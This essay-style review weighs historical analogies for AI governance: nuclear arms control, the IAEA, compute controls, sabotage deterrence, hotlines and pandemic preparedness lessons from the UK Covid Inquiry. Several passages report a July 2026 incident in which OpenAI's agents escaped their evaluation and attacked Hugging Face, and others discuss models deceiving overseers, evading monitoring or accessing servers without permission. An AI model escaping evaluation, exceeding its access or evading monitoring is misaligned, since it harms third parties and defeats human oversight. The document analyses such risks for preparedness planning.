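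Zaidi and Dafoe identify a difficulty with all of these lessons. They judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. American and Soviet interests conflicted around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American administration had largely given up hope. If so, a plan that kept the veto would probably have failed too, and we can't tell from the outcome which clause was the mistake. Zaidi and Dafoe advise readers to study how the participants formed beliefs and made decisions, rather than rely mainly on how a single case turned out.

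We can learn more from the quarrel over sequence than from the outcome, because we can see why the quarrel arose. Each government feared that the other would cheat after it had given something up, and neither could check. An agreement to limit AI training would have the same problem if governments couldn't see into each other's data centres. In other ways, agreement is easier now. Only one side had the bomb in 1946, whereas the United States and China both have companies building advanced AI, so both would give something up under a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe add that today's great powers know more about each other. But the negotiators of 1946 had just seen two cities destroyed, and governments may have to decide about AI before they see such a clear example of the danger.

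In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu and colleagues consider stopping the spread of advanced AI, verified limits on its development, and an international monopoly. They turn to a monopoly, the original American idea, partly because they find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This seems to count against a monopoly too, since the major powers would have to hand over such a technology.

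### An "IAEA for AI"

Governments created a much weaker international agency than the one Acheson and Lilienthal had planned. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and it opened in 1957. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects civil sites in countries without nuclear weapons to check that nobody is diverting material to a military programme. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have proposed a similar agency for AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has pointed to the IAEA as an example.

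Its record is good but hard to measure. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, call its inspections extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. They say it helped reverse most of the violations it found, though not North Korea's, and they counted Iran as a success "thus far". Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so both governments evidently no longer thought inspection and diplomacy were enough.

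President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), ten countries have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, alliances and the cost of a bomb also held countries back, so the whole difference can't be credited to the IAEA. Some efforts to share peaceful nuclear technology even backfired. Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan as countries that received peaceful assistance and later built weapons.

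Afina and Lewis make two objections to copying the agency. They argue that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk, and that talk of one distracts from harms already affecting minorities and poorer countries. They also argue that inspection wouldn't work, because nuclear weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is general-purpose software that people can copy. The second objection would stand even if everyone agreed that AI was dangerous.

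Afina and Lewis prefer other institutions as models. A regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration could oversee staged releases of AI products, with audits and risk assessments, and an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could assemble evidence. Neither would stop a government from secretly training a dangerous model, but Afina and Lewis doubt that anything could.

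Another problem is that the IAEA's main safeguards apply to countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. An exact copy for AI would send inspectors to countries that don't build the most advanced systems and largely exempt the United States and China. Boudreaux argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible because the superpowers, already vulnerable to each other, both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The two leading AI powers might one day want to keep others from building advanced AI, but other countries would have reason to call that arrangement a cartel.

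In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes some of the contrasts that critics draw between AI and nuclear technology. She points out that most proliferation crises were arguments about where peaceful use ended and military use began. The clear line that critics say AI lacks didn't exist in advance for nuclear technology, so diplomats, lawyers and engineers had to negotiate it. They also adopted the controls that states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones. Her account makes the lack of a clear line between safe and dangerous AI look less fatal, but it doesn't help an inspector who can't detect either kind.

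Lessons from nuclear regulation are easier to borrow within one country. The works on domestic regulation in Hatz's review are quite optimistic, partly because a national regulator has legal powers over the companies it inspects. They recommend requiring developers to show in advance that risks stay below set thresholds, as operators of nuclear plants do. One work draws on nuclear liability law, which makes the operator responsible for an accident, often caps the amount it owes and requires insurance. Another suggests that developers decide beforehand which events they must report.

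### Uranium against compute

Many proposals for controlling AI are based on a comparison between the compute needed to train an advanced AI model and the enriched uranium or plutonium needed to make a nuclear bomb. Compute means computing hardware and the time to use it. CyberScoop gives the usual reasoning, which is that an advanced system needs data, algorithms and computing power, and that data and algorithms are almost impossible to control, but only a handful of companies make the necessary chips.

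| Property | Enriched uranium | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Ore is fairly common, but enriching it is slow and expensive | Ordinary chips are everywhere, but few factories can make the most advanced ones |
| Detectability | Traces of material give away secret work | Chips emit no distinctive signal, though a very large data centre is hard to hide |
| Concentration of supply | A limited number of enrichment plants, mostly under state control | One company makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from one supplier |
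| After a theft | The owner has less, and the thief can use it only once in a bomb | The owner of a copied model still has it, and the thief can copy it again |

The main bottleneck in making uranium weapons was enrichment, not the supply of ore. Britain and the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the Second World War, but low-grade ore was so plentiful that by the 1950s controlling the mines no longer looked workable. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, weapons need it at above 90 per cent, and separating it took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. For both nuclear weapons and AI chips, then, the thing to control is a difficult industrial process, and it matters little that the raw materials, uranium ore and sand, are common.

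Technical progress has weakened both bottlenecks. Wartime engineers gave up on centrifuges for enriching uranium, but small teams made them work soon afterwards, and centrifuges proved about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. AI researchers similarly keep finding ways to train a model with less computing power. Early estimates of the fissile material needed for a bomb ranged from 44 tons to a pound or two. But physics sets a fixed minimum for that material, and nobody has found a comparable minimum for the computing power AI needs.

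Suppose limits on chips hold a country to one-hundredth of the leader's compute, while better methods halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability every year. After about seven years, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of more than 100, so the country could train a model as capable as the leader's present one. By contrast, a country with one-hundredth of a critical mass of uranium could not build a bomb however long it waited.

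Detection is harder for compute, but perhaps still possible. Outsiders can find a big data centre by its buildings and power lines, but they can't tell from outside whether its chips are training a dangerous model or streaming films. Mauricio Baker, in a work included in Hatz's review, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments focused on chips and developed the methods early enough.

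The comparison holds best for supply. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which argues against the analogy, reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, that it relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and that Nvidia dominates their design. Uranium would have been easier to control in 1946 if its industry had been this concentrated.

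The comparison fails once someone copies a model's weights. Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with the material they find. This works because uranium can't be copied, so a missing kilogram has to be accounted for. A company whose model has been copied still has the model, so nothing is missing. The thief also skips the training run that the chip controls were meant to prevent, and needs only enough hardware to run the model. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work on compute governance Hatz discusses, accept this limit and borrow only the general idea of controlling an input.

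AI Frontiers doubts that even this will work. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to develop substitutes, and freely available models may soon be good enough for most purposes. The article concedes that export controls can give a country time before its competitors catch up. Supporters of chip controls could accept most of this and reply that the nuclear regime didn't stop all proliferation either, and that a delay is valuable if governments use it. The two sides would then disagree about how long the delay would last, what it would cost the countries that sell chips, and what those countries would do with the time.

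### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose an AI version of mutual assured destruction. During the Cold War, neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, no state would try to gain dominance through superintelligence because it would know that its rivals could sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres.

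Mutual assured destruction deterred states from using weapons they already had, but it did little to stop the two superpowers building more, and they brought the world's total to well over 50,000 warheads. Despite its similar name, MAIM is supposed to deter states from building a technology in the first place, by threatening to strike first. Better nuclear precedents might be the Allied sabotage of heavy-water plants that supplied the German programme, or the 2025 strikes on Iran. Both were attacks by one side, during or close to a war, so neither shows whether two great powers could threaten each other's projects and remain at peace.

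MAIM also needs a threshold for attack that both sides can recognize. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one that won't. AI Frontiers argues that AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't. The article grants, though, that superintelligence could bring a sudden advantage. If the rise is gradual, a state has to choose a point at which to attack, and its rival may not know where that point is. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack, further nuclear weapons add little, but there is no obvious level at which more capable AI stops being worth having. So the rivals might never reach a stable balance.

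Copying also makes sabotage less reliable. Bombing a data centre doesn't destroy a model if its owner has stored the weights elsewhere, and a state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to store copies.

Defenders can plausibly reply that a threat of limited sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear war, and that states will probably consider such attacks whether or not anyone names the strategy. But the nuclear vocabulary doesn't settle the main question, because Seth Baum and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, use deterrence to argue for nearly the opposite. They suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure, which would protect the same data centres that states threaten under MAIM.

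Hatz's review also gives a better example of using a borrowed concept. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues combined the security dilemma of an arms race with features of patent races, such as the advantage of finishing first. In their model, investing in safety can increase danger if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner, a result that isn't obvious from arms races or patent races alone. Other researchers can examine the assumptions behind that result without believing that AI is like a bomb.

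### When another technology fits better

Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND compared nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering because people had proposed elements of each as models for governing AI. He limited the comparison to generative AI and asked what AI would have to be like for each model to fit.

| Technology | How people governed it | Result | When it suits AI |
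|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | States controlled materials, tests and delivery systems | Slow spread of weapons, but large arsenals remain | AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor |
| Internet | Governments paid for early work, then left standards to private bodies | Rapid innovation, with less power for governments to protect their own interests | AI poses little risk to safety or national security |
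| Encryption | The United States restricted exports of strong products | Determined users got them anyway, and security suffered | Mainly a warning against trying to control cheap software |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists paused some experiments and agreed on rules | Wide compliance at first, weaker agreement later | AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, and researchers can agree on norms |

The history of encryption should worry people who want to restrict the spread of AI models. From the 1970s the US government treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export, even as banks and online shops came to need them. American software firms lost sales to foreign competitors. Engineers also built weaker, exportable options into technical standards, and some of the resulting flaws lasted for decades. In 2023 researchers found vulnerabilities linked to this practice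 in a radio standard used by police and ambulance crews, whose communications were less secure because of a policy meant to improve security.

Early efforts to control genetic engineering went better. In the early 1970s, scientists who could combine DNA from different organisms worried that a modified microbe might cause cancer. They voluntarily stopped some experiments, and in 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming. Vermeer attributes this success partly to a small research community and a narrow technical question. Scientists agreed less once they could edit human embryos, and in 2018 a researcher in China announced the first gene-edited babies. Vermeer thinks a pause on AI would also fail without a consensus on the risks, and notes that developers promptly ignored the pause proposed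 in 2023.

His conditions are more useful than deciding which technology AI resembles, because the answer may change over time for a single model. While only its developer can afford to train it, the nuclear row fits fairly well. Once someone leaks the weights, or better methods make an equivalent model cheap to train, controls on it face the same problems as controls on encryption. A government that relied on chip inspections would need a second plan for that stage, preferably prepared in advance.

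### Hotlines and response teams

Some nuclear preparations aim only to prevent misunderstandings or deal with emergencies. They are the closest to what most people mean by preparedness, and they don't require states to give up their weapons. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that although the Baruch Plan failed, the Cold War rivals later accepted protocols and shared safety technologies.

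During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the following year. In the Middle East war of 1967, President Johnson used the link to explain why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged US ship, so that Soviet leaders wouldn't mistake them for an attack. An agreement in 1971 required each side to notify the other immediately of an accident or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation.

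A hotline seems useful for AI for the same reason it is useful for nuclear weapons. If an AI system attacks a foreign power station, the victim may take it for an act of war, and a quick, credible explanation could prevent retaliation. But Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing in 1967, while the government of a country where an AI company operates may know nothing about what the company's systems are doing. In the first week after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had not yet traced it to its own agents, so a president using a hotline could only have given a sincere but mistaken denial. A hotline for AI therefore depends on companies detecting incidents and reporting them quickly.

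After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*. Its purpose resembles that of the nuclear hotline, but that doesn't show that either government used the analogy to justify it. The channel makes sense without the analogy, because two countries that can hurt each other by accident have a reason to be able to talk. The governments will still have to agree on which incidents to report. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement could name a nuclear detonation as the event to avoid, but AI has no single equivalent.

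Sharing safety technology may be harder than sharing a telephone line. Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation, also in Hatz's review, finds that sharing complex technologies requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing sensitive information. He applies this to proposals for an AI version of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. An American company that helped a Chinese one install such a lock might have to reveal how its models work.

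The United States formed the Nuclear Emergency Search Team for domestic emergencies in the mid-1970s, after an extortionist claimed to have a nuclear bomb in Boston. Its specialists, drawn from the national laboratories, assess whether a threat is credible, search for radioactive material and help to disable a device. It is now called the Nuclear Emergency Support Team. Its search and disabling methods would not help against an AI model running on rented servers in several countries, because the model has no radiation signature and is not a single object in one place.

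Threat assessment would carry over better to AI. Suppose a criminal group claims to have stolen a model's weights and threatens to release them. Officials would need to know within hours whether the claim was plausible and what harm people could do with the model, and few police forces could tell them. Specialists on call could examine any sample the group had sent and ask the developer to check its logs, but only if they already had security clearances, contacts and a legal right to the company's records.

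## How well did earlier emergency plans work?

A government that copies a pandemic office or a nuclear emergency team for AI assumes that the original helped. Testing that assumption is the first of the three checks. It is hard to do because a government may use an emergency plan only once in decades, and nobody can rerun the emergency without the plan. COVID-19 offered an unusually good chance because almost every country faced the same virus within a few months, and two organisations had scored countries' preparations just beforehand.

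### Scores and deaths

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries using 140 questions in six categories, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*. Topics included laboratories, trained epidemiologists, response plans and whether a country had ever rehearsed those plans. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. By June 2023, official figures put deaths involving COVID-19 above 225,000 in the UK and above one million in the US.

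Within months, researchers began comparing countries' scores with their deaths. The 2020 study *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* used deaths per million people up to 11 March and 1 July of that year. It tested both the Index and the Joint External Evaluation, a separate assessment of countries' health security. If preparation saved lives, the correlation between scores and deaths should have been negative. It was 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, so higher scores were weakly associated with more deaths. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* describes one result in which the Index predicted performance poorly across 195 countries, and another in which the higher scorers among 38 mostly rich countries tended to do worse. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed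 countries fared worse*, most published tests found that the Index had failed.

These early comparisons used data from when many countries had barely had a first wave. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and the UK for longer. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between Index scores and deaths per person was 0.52, which again suggested that preparation did harm. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher scores now went with fewer deaths, as the Index's designers had expected. But the reversal is based on a small group of countries, and vaccines had arrived by then. Europe's high-scoring countries also tend to be richer, so preparation may explain only part of the difference in deaths.

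Comparisons are also difficult because better-prepared countries can identify more of their deaths. If two countries each lose 1,000 people, but one has the laboratories to identify 900 of the deaths and the other identifies 300, the better-prepared country appears to have done three times as badly. Countries with good laboratories also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 killed mainly older people. A 2024 analysis, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, adjusted for undercounting, age and national income. The table gives its results 300 days after each country's first reported case. A ratio of 0.90 means that a 10 per cent higher score went with about 10 per cent fewer deaths, and 1.00 means no difference.

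| Deaths compared | Ratio for each 10 per cent on the Index | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| As countries reported them | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for unreported deaths | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for unreported deaths and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

The last range barely includes "no difference". After 100 days the fully corrected effect was larger and clearer, at 0.84 (0.75 to 0.95), as one would expect if preparation mainly helps a country through the first wave. But the correction relies on estimates of unrecorded deaths, and a comparison of countries can't separate the effect of good preparation from that of a competent civil service or a trusting public. The early verdict that preparedness was useless looks wrong. The later work supports a modest benefit, though a top-ranked country could still do badly.

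### Why a highly ranked country failed

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which could compel witnesses and documents, examined Britain's preparedness in its first module. In July 2024, its chair concluded in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024) that the country had been "ill prepared for dealing with a catastrophic emergency" of any kind, and that it had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

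The UK's only central pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, a reasonable choice because influenza was and still is the largest predictable threat. The strategy assumed that half the population might fall ill and 2.5 per cent of those might die, which meant up to 837,500 deaths in the population of 2020. It also assumed that a new virus would almost certainly spread whatever the government did, so it set out how to cope with the deaths and contained little about preventing them. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that this was a significantly bigger error than targeting the wrong virus. He had reason to blame a strategy written before his time, although he had been responsible for it since 2018. His point still seems right, because the lack of plans for preventing deaths would also have mattered in a severe influenza pandemic.

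Britain had a programme for stopping outbreaks of rare and dangerous infections such as Ebola by tracing contacts and isolating patients. But its four centres for airborne diseases had eight beds between them, and the public health agency planned for a few hundred cases at most. The programme's methods were right, but officials never combined it with Britain's other plan, which expected millions of cases and had no method for stopping them.

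In February 2016 British officials rehearsed an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS in Exercise Alice. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases. The participants asked how South Korea had handled MERS the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody completed the briefing paper or the comparison.

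Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016. Over three days, more than 950 people worked through the seventh week of an imaginary influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, and drew 22 detailed lessons. In June 2020, work on 14 of them was still incomplete. The board created to act on them did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while civil servants prepared for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal. Hallett notes that the work would have been late even without those preparations. Social care, much of which is run by councils in England, was a weak point in the exercise. Yet the councils' national association did not obtain the Cygnus report until 2020, after another body went to court.

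Many witnesses blamed groupthink, including the former prime minister David Cameron and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty. Jenny Harries, who headed the UK Health Security Agency when she gave evidence in 2023, rejected that explanation. So did Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness on public health structures, who stressed how well known the weaknesses already were. Hallett accepts groupthink as part of the cause but observes that the word only describes an outcome. The disagreement affects the remedy. Outside critics can help when officials all share a mistaken belief, as they did about whether a virus could be stopped, but can do much less when officials have read a report listing the faults and have no staff to fix them.

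Hallett's ten recommendations deal with both problems. She says each of the UK's four governments should replace the system in which a single department takes the lead with one ministerial committee for major emergencies. A new independent statutory body should advise them. The governments should consider a range of scenarios, revise their strategy and hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and use "red teams" of outsiders to look for flaws. They should publish the findings within three months of any exercise and an action plan within six.

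The deadlines for publishing would address the best-documented failure, because they would have made it obvious by mid-2017 that most of the Cygnus lessons had no schedule. The case for red teams is less certain, because expert challenge groups had already contributed to the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 and the planning errors remained, although some of those groups had little say in what they examined.

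South Korea and Taiwan provide the Inquiry's best evidence that preparation can work. After MERS, South Korea built up spare hospital capacity and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan made similar changes after SARS. Both found and isolated carriers early in 2020. Each had changed its system in response to one coronavirus and then did well against another, whereas people planning for AI have no earlier case that similar to learn from.

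### Panic and neglect

Public health specialists call what happened to the Cygnus lessons a cycle of "panic and neglect". Governments spend freely and promise reform during an outbreak, then turn their attention and money elsewhere. Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues say in *Responding to Pandemic Risk* that this cycle has continued since COVID-19, and that in many places the public's indifference to preparation has turned into active resistance.

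American spending on health preparedness has followed the cycle, rising after a scare and then falling. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress gave the main federal programme for state and local health preparedness about $940 million for 2002. By 2017 its funding had fallen to about $670 million, a cut of more than a quarter before adjusting for inflation. In 2022, with COVID-19 still spreading, the White House asked for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for future biological threats, but Congress did not pass the plan. Panic can also waste money. In 1976 the United States vaccinated millions of people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

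Ministers' incentives help explain why preparation is neglected. Sharma and colleagues cite modelling that estimates a roughly 20 per cent chance of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 within ten years. If the risk is spread evenly, a minister who holds office for two years has about a 4 per cent chance of facing one (1 − 0.8^0.2). The same modelling gives an average of about 2.5 million deaths a year over the long run, comparable to the toll of the worst infectious diseases. The minister has to fund preparation now but will probably have left office before anyone needs it, and other countries get some of the benefit without paying.

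Governments can also plan too closely around the last emergency. In the modelling, expected losses from influenza are about twice those from new coronaviruses, so a country that rebuilt its plans around COVID-19 would repeat Britain's mistake of planning around one disease, with coronaviruses in place of influenza. Sharma and colleagues recommend capacities that work against many threats instead of rigid plans. They also favour equipment with an everyday use, such as better ventilation, which people still support between emergencies. They acknowledge that economic studies of these measures are scarce, and their ranking of priorities draws on expert opinion.

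### Plans written to reassure

The British planners at least had experience of influenza. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (1999) studied managers and experts who had no relevant experience of what they were planning for, such as rebuilding society after a nuclear war. He calls their plans "fantasy documents". In them, the planners promise to control something that may be uncontrollable, and the documents persuade people that a dangerous system is safe and that the experts are in charge. The planners needn't be lying, since their jobs require them to think that the task can be done.

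Before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound in 1989, oil companies already had to have a plan for cleaning up huge spills there. According to the publisher's description of Clarke's book, the accepted approach was pieced together from guesses based on smaller spills, and most of those clean-ups had failed. A plan like this can do more harm than having none if it helps a company get permission to ship the oil.

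Civil defence against nuclear war is Clarke's most extreme case. The US Post Office had a plan for delivering the mail after an atomic attack. Within months of the end of the Second World War, American strategists had begun planning to mobilise the public for a third. Oakes (1993) writes in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* that the strategists had to prepare people for an imaginary war, because the United States had been neither invaded nor occupied. Decades later, James Holton of the Federal Emergency Management Agency told the journalist Ed Zuckerman that public hostility obliged the agency to plan "in a low-key way". He expected people to listen once an international crisis had frightened them. The agency was so relying on millions of people to follow instructions it avoided discussing with them in advance.

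No nuclear attack came, so nobody knows how many people the plans would have saved. Some measures could have worked in some wars. Shelters, for example, reduce exposure to fallout for people far enough from the explosions, so it would be wrong to dismiss civil defence entirely. Clarke's objection applies best to promises about life after an attack, where planners assumed there would still be usable roads, fuel and postmen.

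Britain's 2011 strategy fits Clarke's description only in part. It reassured ministers, and Hancock said advisers had told him the UK was among the best-placed countries. But the government had also run an exercise, Cygnus, that found the plans inadequate. An organisation interested only in appearances would be very unlikely to do that. Clarke thinks society would be safer if organisations admitted what they can't control. The Cygnus report did admit this, but few people outside government had access to it.

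Andrew Lakoff, another American sociologist, asks how preparedness came to seem the natural response to so many different dangers. In *Unprepared* (2017) and earlier essays, he traces its methods from Cold War civil defence through planning for natural disasters to public health. Insurers use records of past events to calculate a risk and spread its cost, but preparedness planners deal with events too rare or too new for that. Instead, they imagine such an event in detail, act it out and look for weak points. Officials who think this way treat each disaster as a failure to prepare and call for more preparation.

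Lakoff's account doesn't imply that preparation is useless, but it draws attention to what this way of governing leaves out. Hallett reports that high rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity, and hospitals that were already full in normal times, made the UK more vulnerable to COVID-19, but her ten recommendations concern committees, strategies, data, exercises and advice. She says that decisions about health spending belong to elected politicians. Even so, improving people's health beforehand might have saved more lives than improving a committee. An emergency office for AI could similarly take attention away from decisions about which systems companies may build.

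### What remains when the plan fails

Defenders of planning can answer much of this by arguing that even a bad plan makes people meet, learn who does what and practise deciding under pressure, and that these habits outlast the plan. If so, the failure of the 2011 strategy is weak evidence about the value of the work behind it.

The Inquiry heard some evidence for this view. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, said that preparing for a no-deal departure from the European Union had made the government "match fit" for COVID-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy, learned more about supply chains and increased its stocks of critical medicines. But the preparation had also taken people away from pandemic work. In Exercise Cygnus, officials asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country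 to save more lives. He refused, which revealed a problem that a document probably could not have, and officials afterwards wrote new procedures for such decisions.

However, this testimony comes from politicians describing their own work, and it doesn't measure how much the contacts and habits helped. Habits can also mislead. During Cygnus, participants relied on their memories of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009, which had given the government false confidence, instead of consulting the plans. Contacts disappear when officials change jobs, and an exercise can't create them for people it leaves out. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, the groups of local services that respond to emergencies, took part in Cygnus.

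### What this means for AI plans

Most of the measures that Wasil and colleagues, Mengesha, and Wilkinson and colleagues borrow for AI have a counterpart in earlier emergency plans, but the evidence is much stronger for some measures than for others.

| Part of an AI plan | Evidence from earlier emergencies | What planners are still assuming |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Fairly good: country comparisons and the East Asian cases agree | That AI systems can't evade the monitoring |
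| Staff and tools that can expand quickly | Good in a few cases | That the skills needed will be similar from one incident to the next |
| Exercises | Good at finding faults, poor at getting them fixed | That somebody will have the money and authority to act |
| Triggers for emergency powers | Mixed: authorities often waited for proof | That officials will act on a warning they could still explain away |
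| Stockpiles | Mixed: supplies existed but didn't always reach people | That a shutdown tool will work on a system nobody has yet built |
| A standing office or committee | Weak: several existed in Britain and stopped meeting | That the office will keep its staff in quiet years |

Detection is the part of emergency planning with the best evidence behind it. In the 2024 country comparison, scores on the detection part of the Joint External Evaluation had the strongest link with fewer deaths, with a ratio of 0.73 (0.63 to 0.86). This doesn't prove that better detection reduced deaths, but the mechanism is fairly clear, since a country can't isolate infected people it hasn't identified. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so investing in detection seems a sensible first step for AI too.

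The triggers for emergency plans need more care than they usually get. By mid-January 2020, evidence was mounting that the new virus spread between people, but many authorities waited for definitive proof. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency a month after the first reports of the outbreak. A trigger for AI that requires officials to confirm that a model is deceiving its overseers could cause the same delay. A trigger based on something they can observe immediately, such as a model accessing a server without permission, would produce more false alarms but leave time to respond.

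The permanent secretary of the UK health department told the Inquiry that national stocks of protective equipment never ran out, though some places ran short. Hancock described logistical problems in getting to the stores. Similarly, an AI developer might have a shutdown tool, but the cloud company running a stolen copy of its model might never have installed it. An inexpensive drill could reveal this, provided the cloud company took part.

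The evidence is weakest for standing offices, although people often propose them first. Britain's boards and committees had a mandate, but they failed because their staff had more urgent work and nobody outside could see that they had stopped. An AI office could reduce that risk by doing useful work every week, such as testing models or investigating small incidents, and by publishing a list of unfinished actions.

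Wasil and colleagues' three scenarios are a reasonable start for exercises, but an agency that rehearsed only those could be unprepared for a different emergency, as British planners were after preparing for influenza. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 matched none of the three. An agency that had practised tracing an unknown system, contacting its developer and cutting off its servers could still have used all of those skills, whichever scenario it had practised them on.

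## Which comparisons argue against emergency planning for AI?

Some writers compare AI to technologies that societies absorbed over decades, such as electricity and printing, and conclude that ordinary regulators, courts and employers should handle most of the response. A planner who starts from aliens, pandemics or atomic bombs will probably end up with an emergency plan, because people write such plans for things that arrive suddenly and overwhelm ordinary institutions.

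### Electricity and the slow factory

The best-known of these comparisons is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that its effects will take decades to spread. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal.

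They argue that after a method such as the large language model is invented, companies still have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws often have to change. Electric dynamos had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners rebuilt them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

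Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

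Electricity spread slowly because factories had to reorganise to use it, and businesses adopting AI have to reorganise too. But electricity also needed new wires to every building, whereas AI reaches users over existing networks, often free and on the day of release. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to AI isn't the same as using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day.

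The two authors accept that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption, since criminals and spies don't have to reorganise a factory. The history of electricity is therefore a reason to doubt that AI will suddenly replace office workers, but it isn't evidence about how fast cyberattacks will grow, so the authors need a separate argument about those.

### Resilience in place of non-proliferation

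To protect against attacks, they argue, governments should invest in resilience, meaning a society's capacity to deal with harm, instead of trying to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a persuasive email. The request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so refusing it would also block honest users. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect against fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. The equivalent for biological weapons is screening orders for dangerous materials.

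Narayanan and Kapoor think non-proliferation would fail because the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would leave society dependent on a single barrier. If every application relied on models from a few companies, a flaw in one model could affect all the applications built on it, just as worms spread widely when most computers ran Microsoft Windows.

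Another argument against emergency planning compares AI accidents to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. The reasoning is that countries raced to build bombs but not unsafe power stations, because a country that neglected safety suffered the consequences itself. This is only partly true, because the harm can also reach others. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe, and when OpenAI's agents escaped their evaluation in July 2026, the victim was another company.

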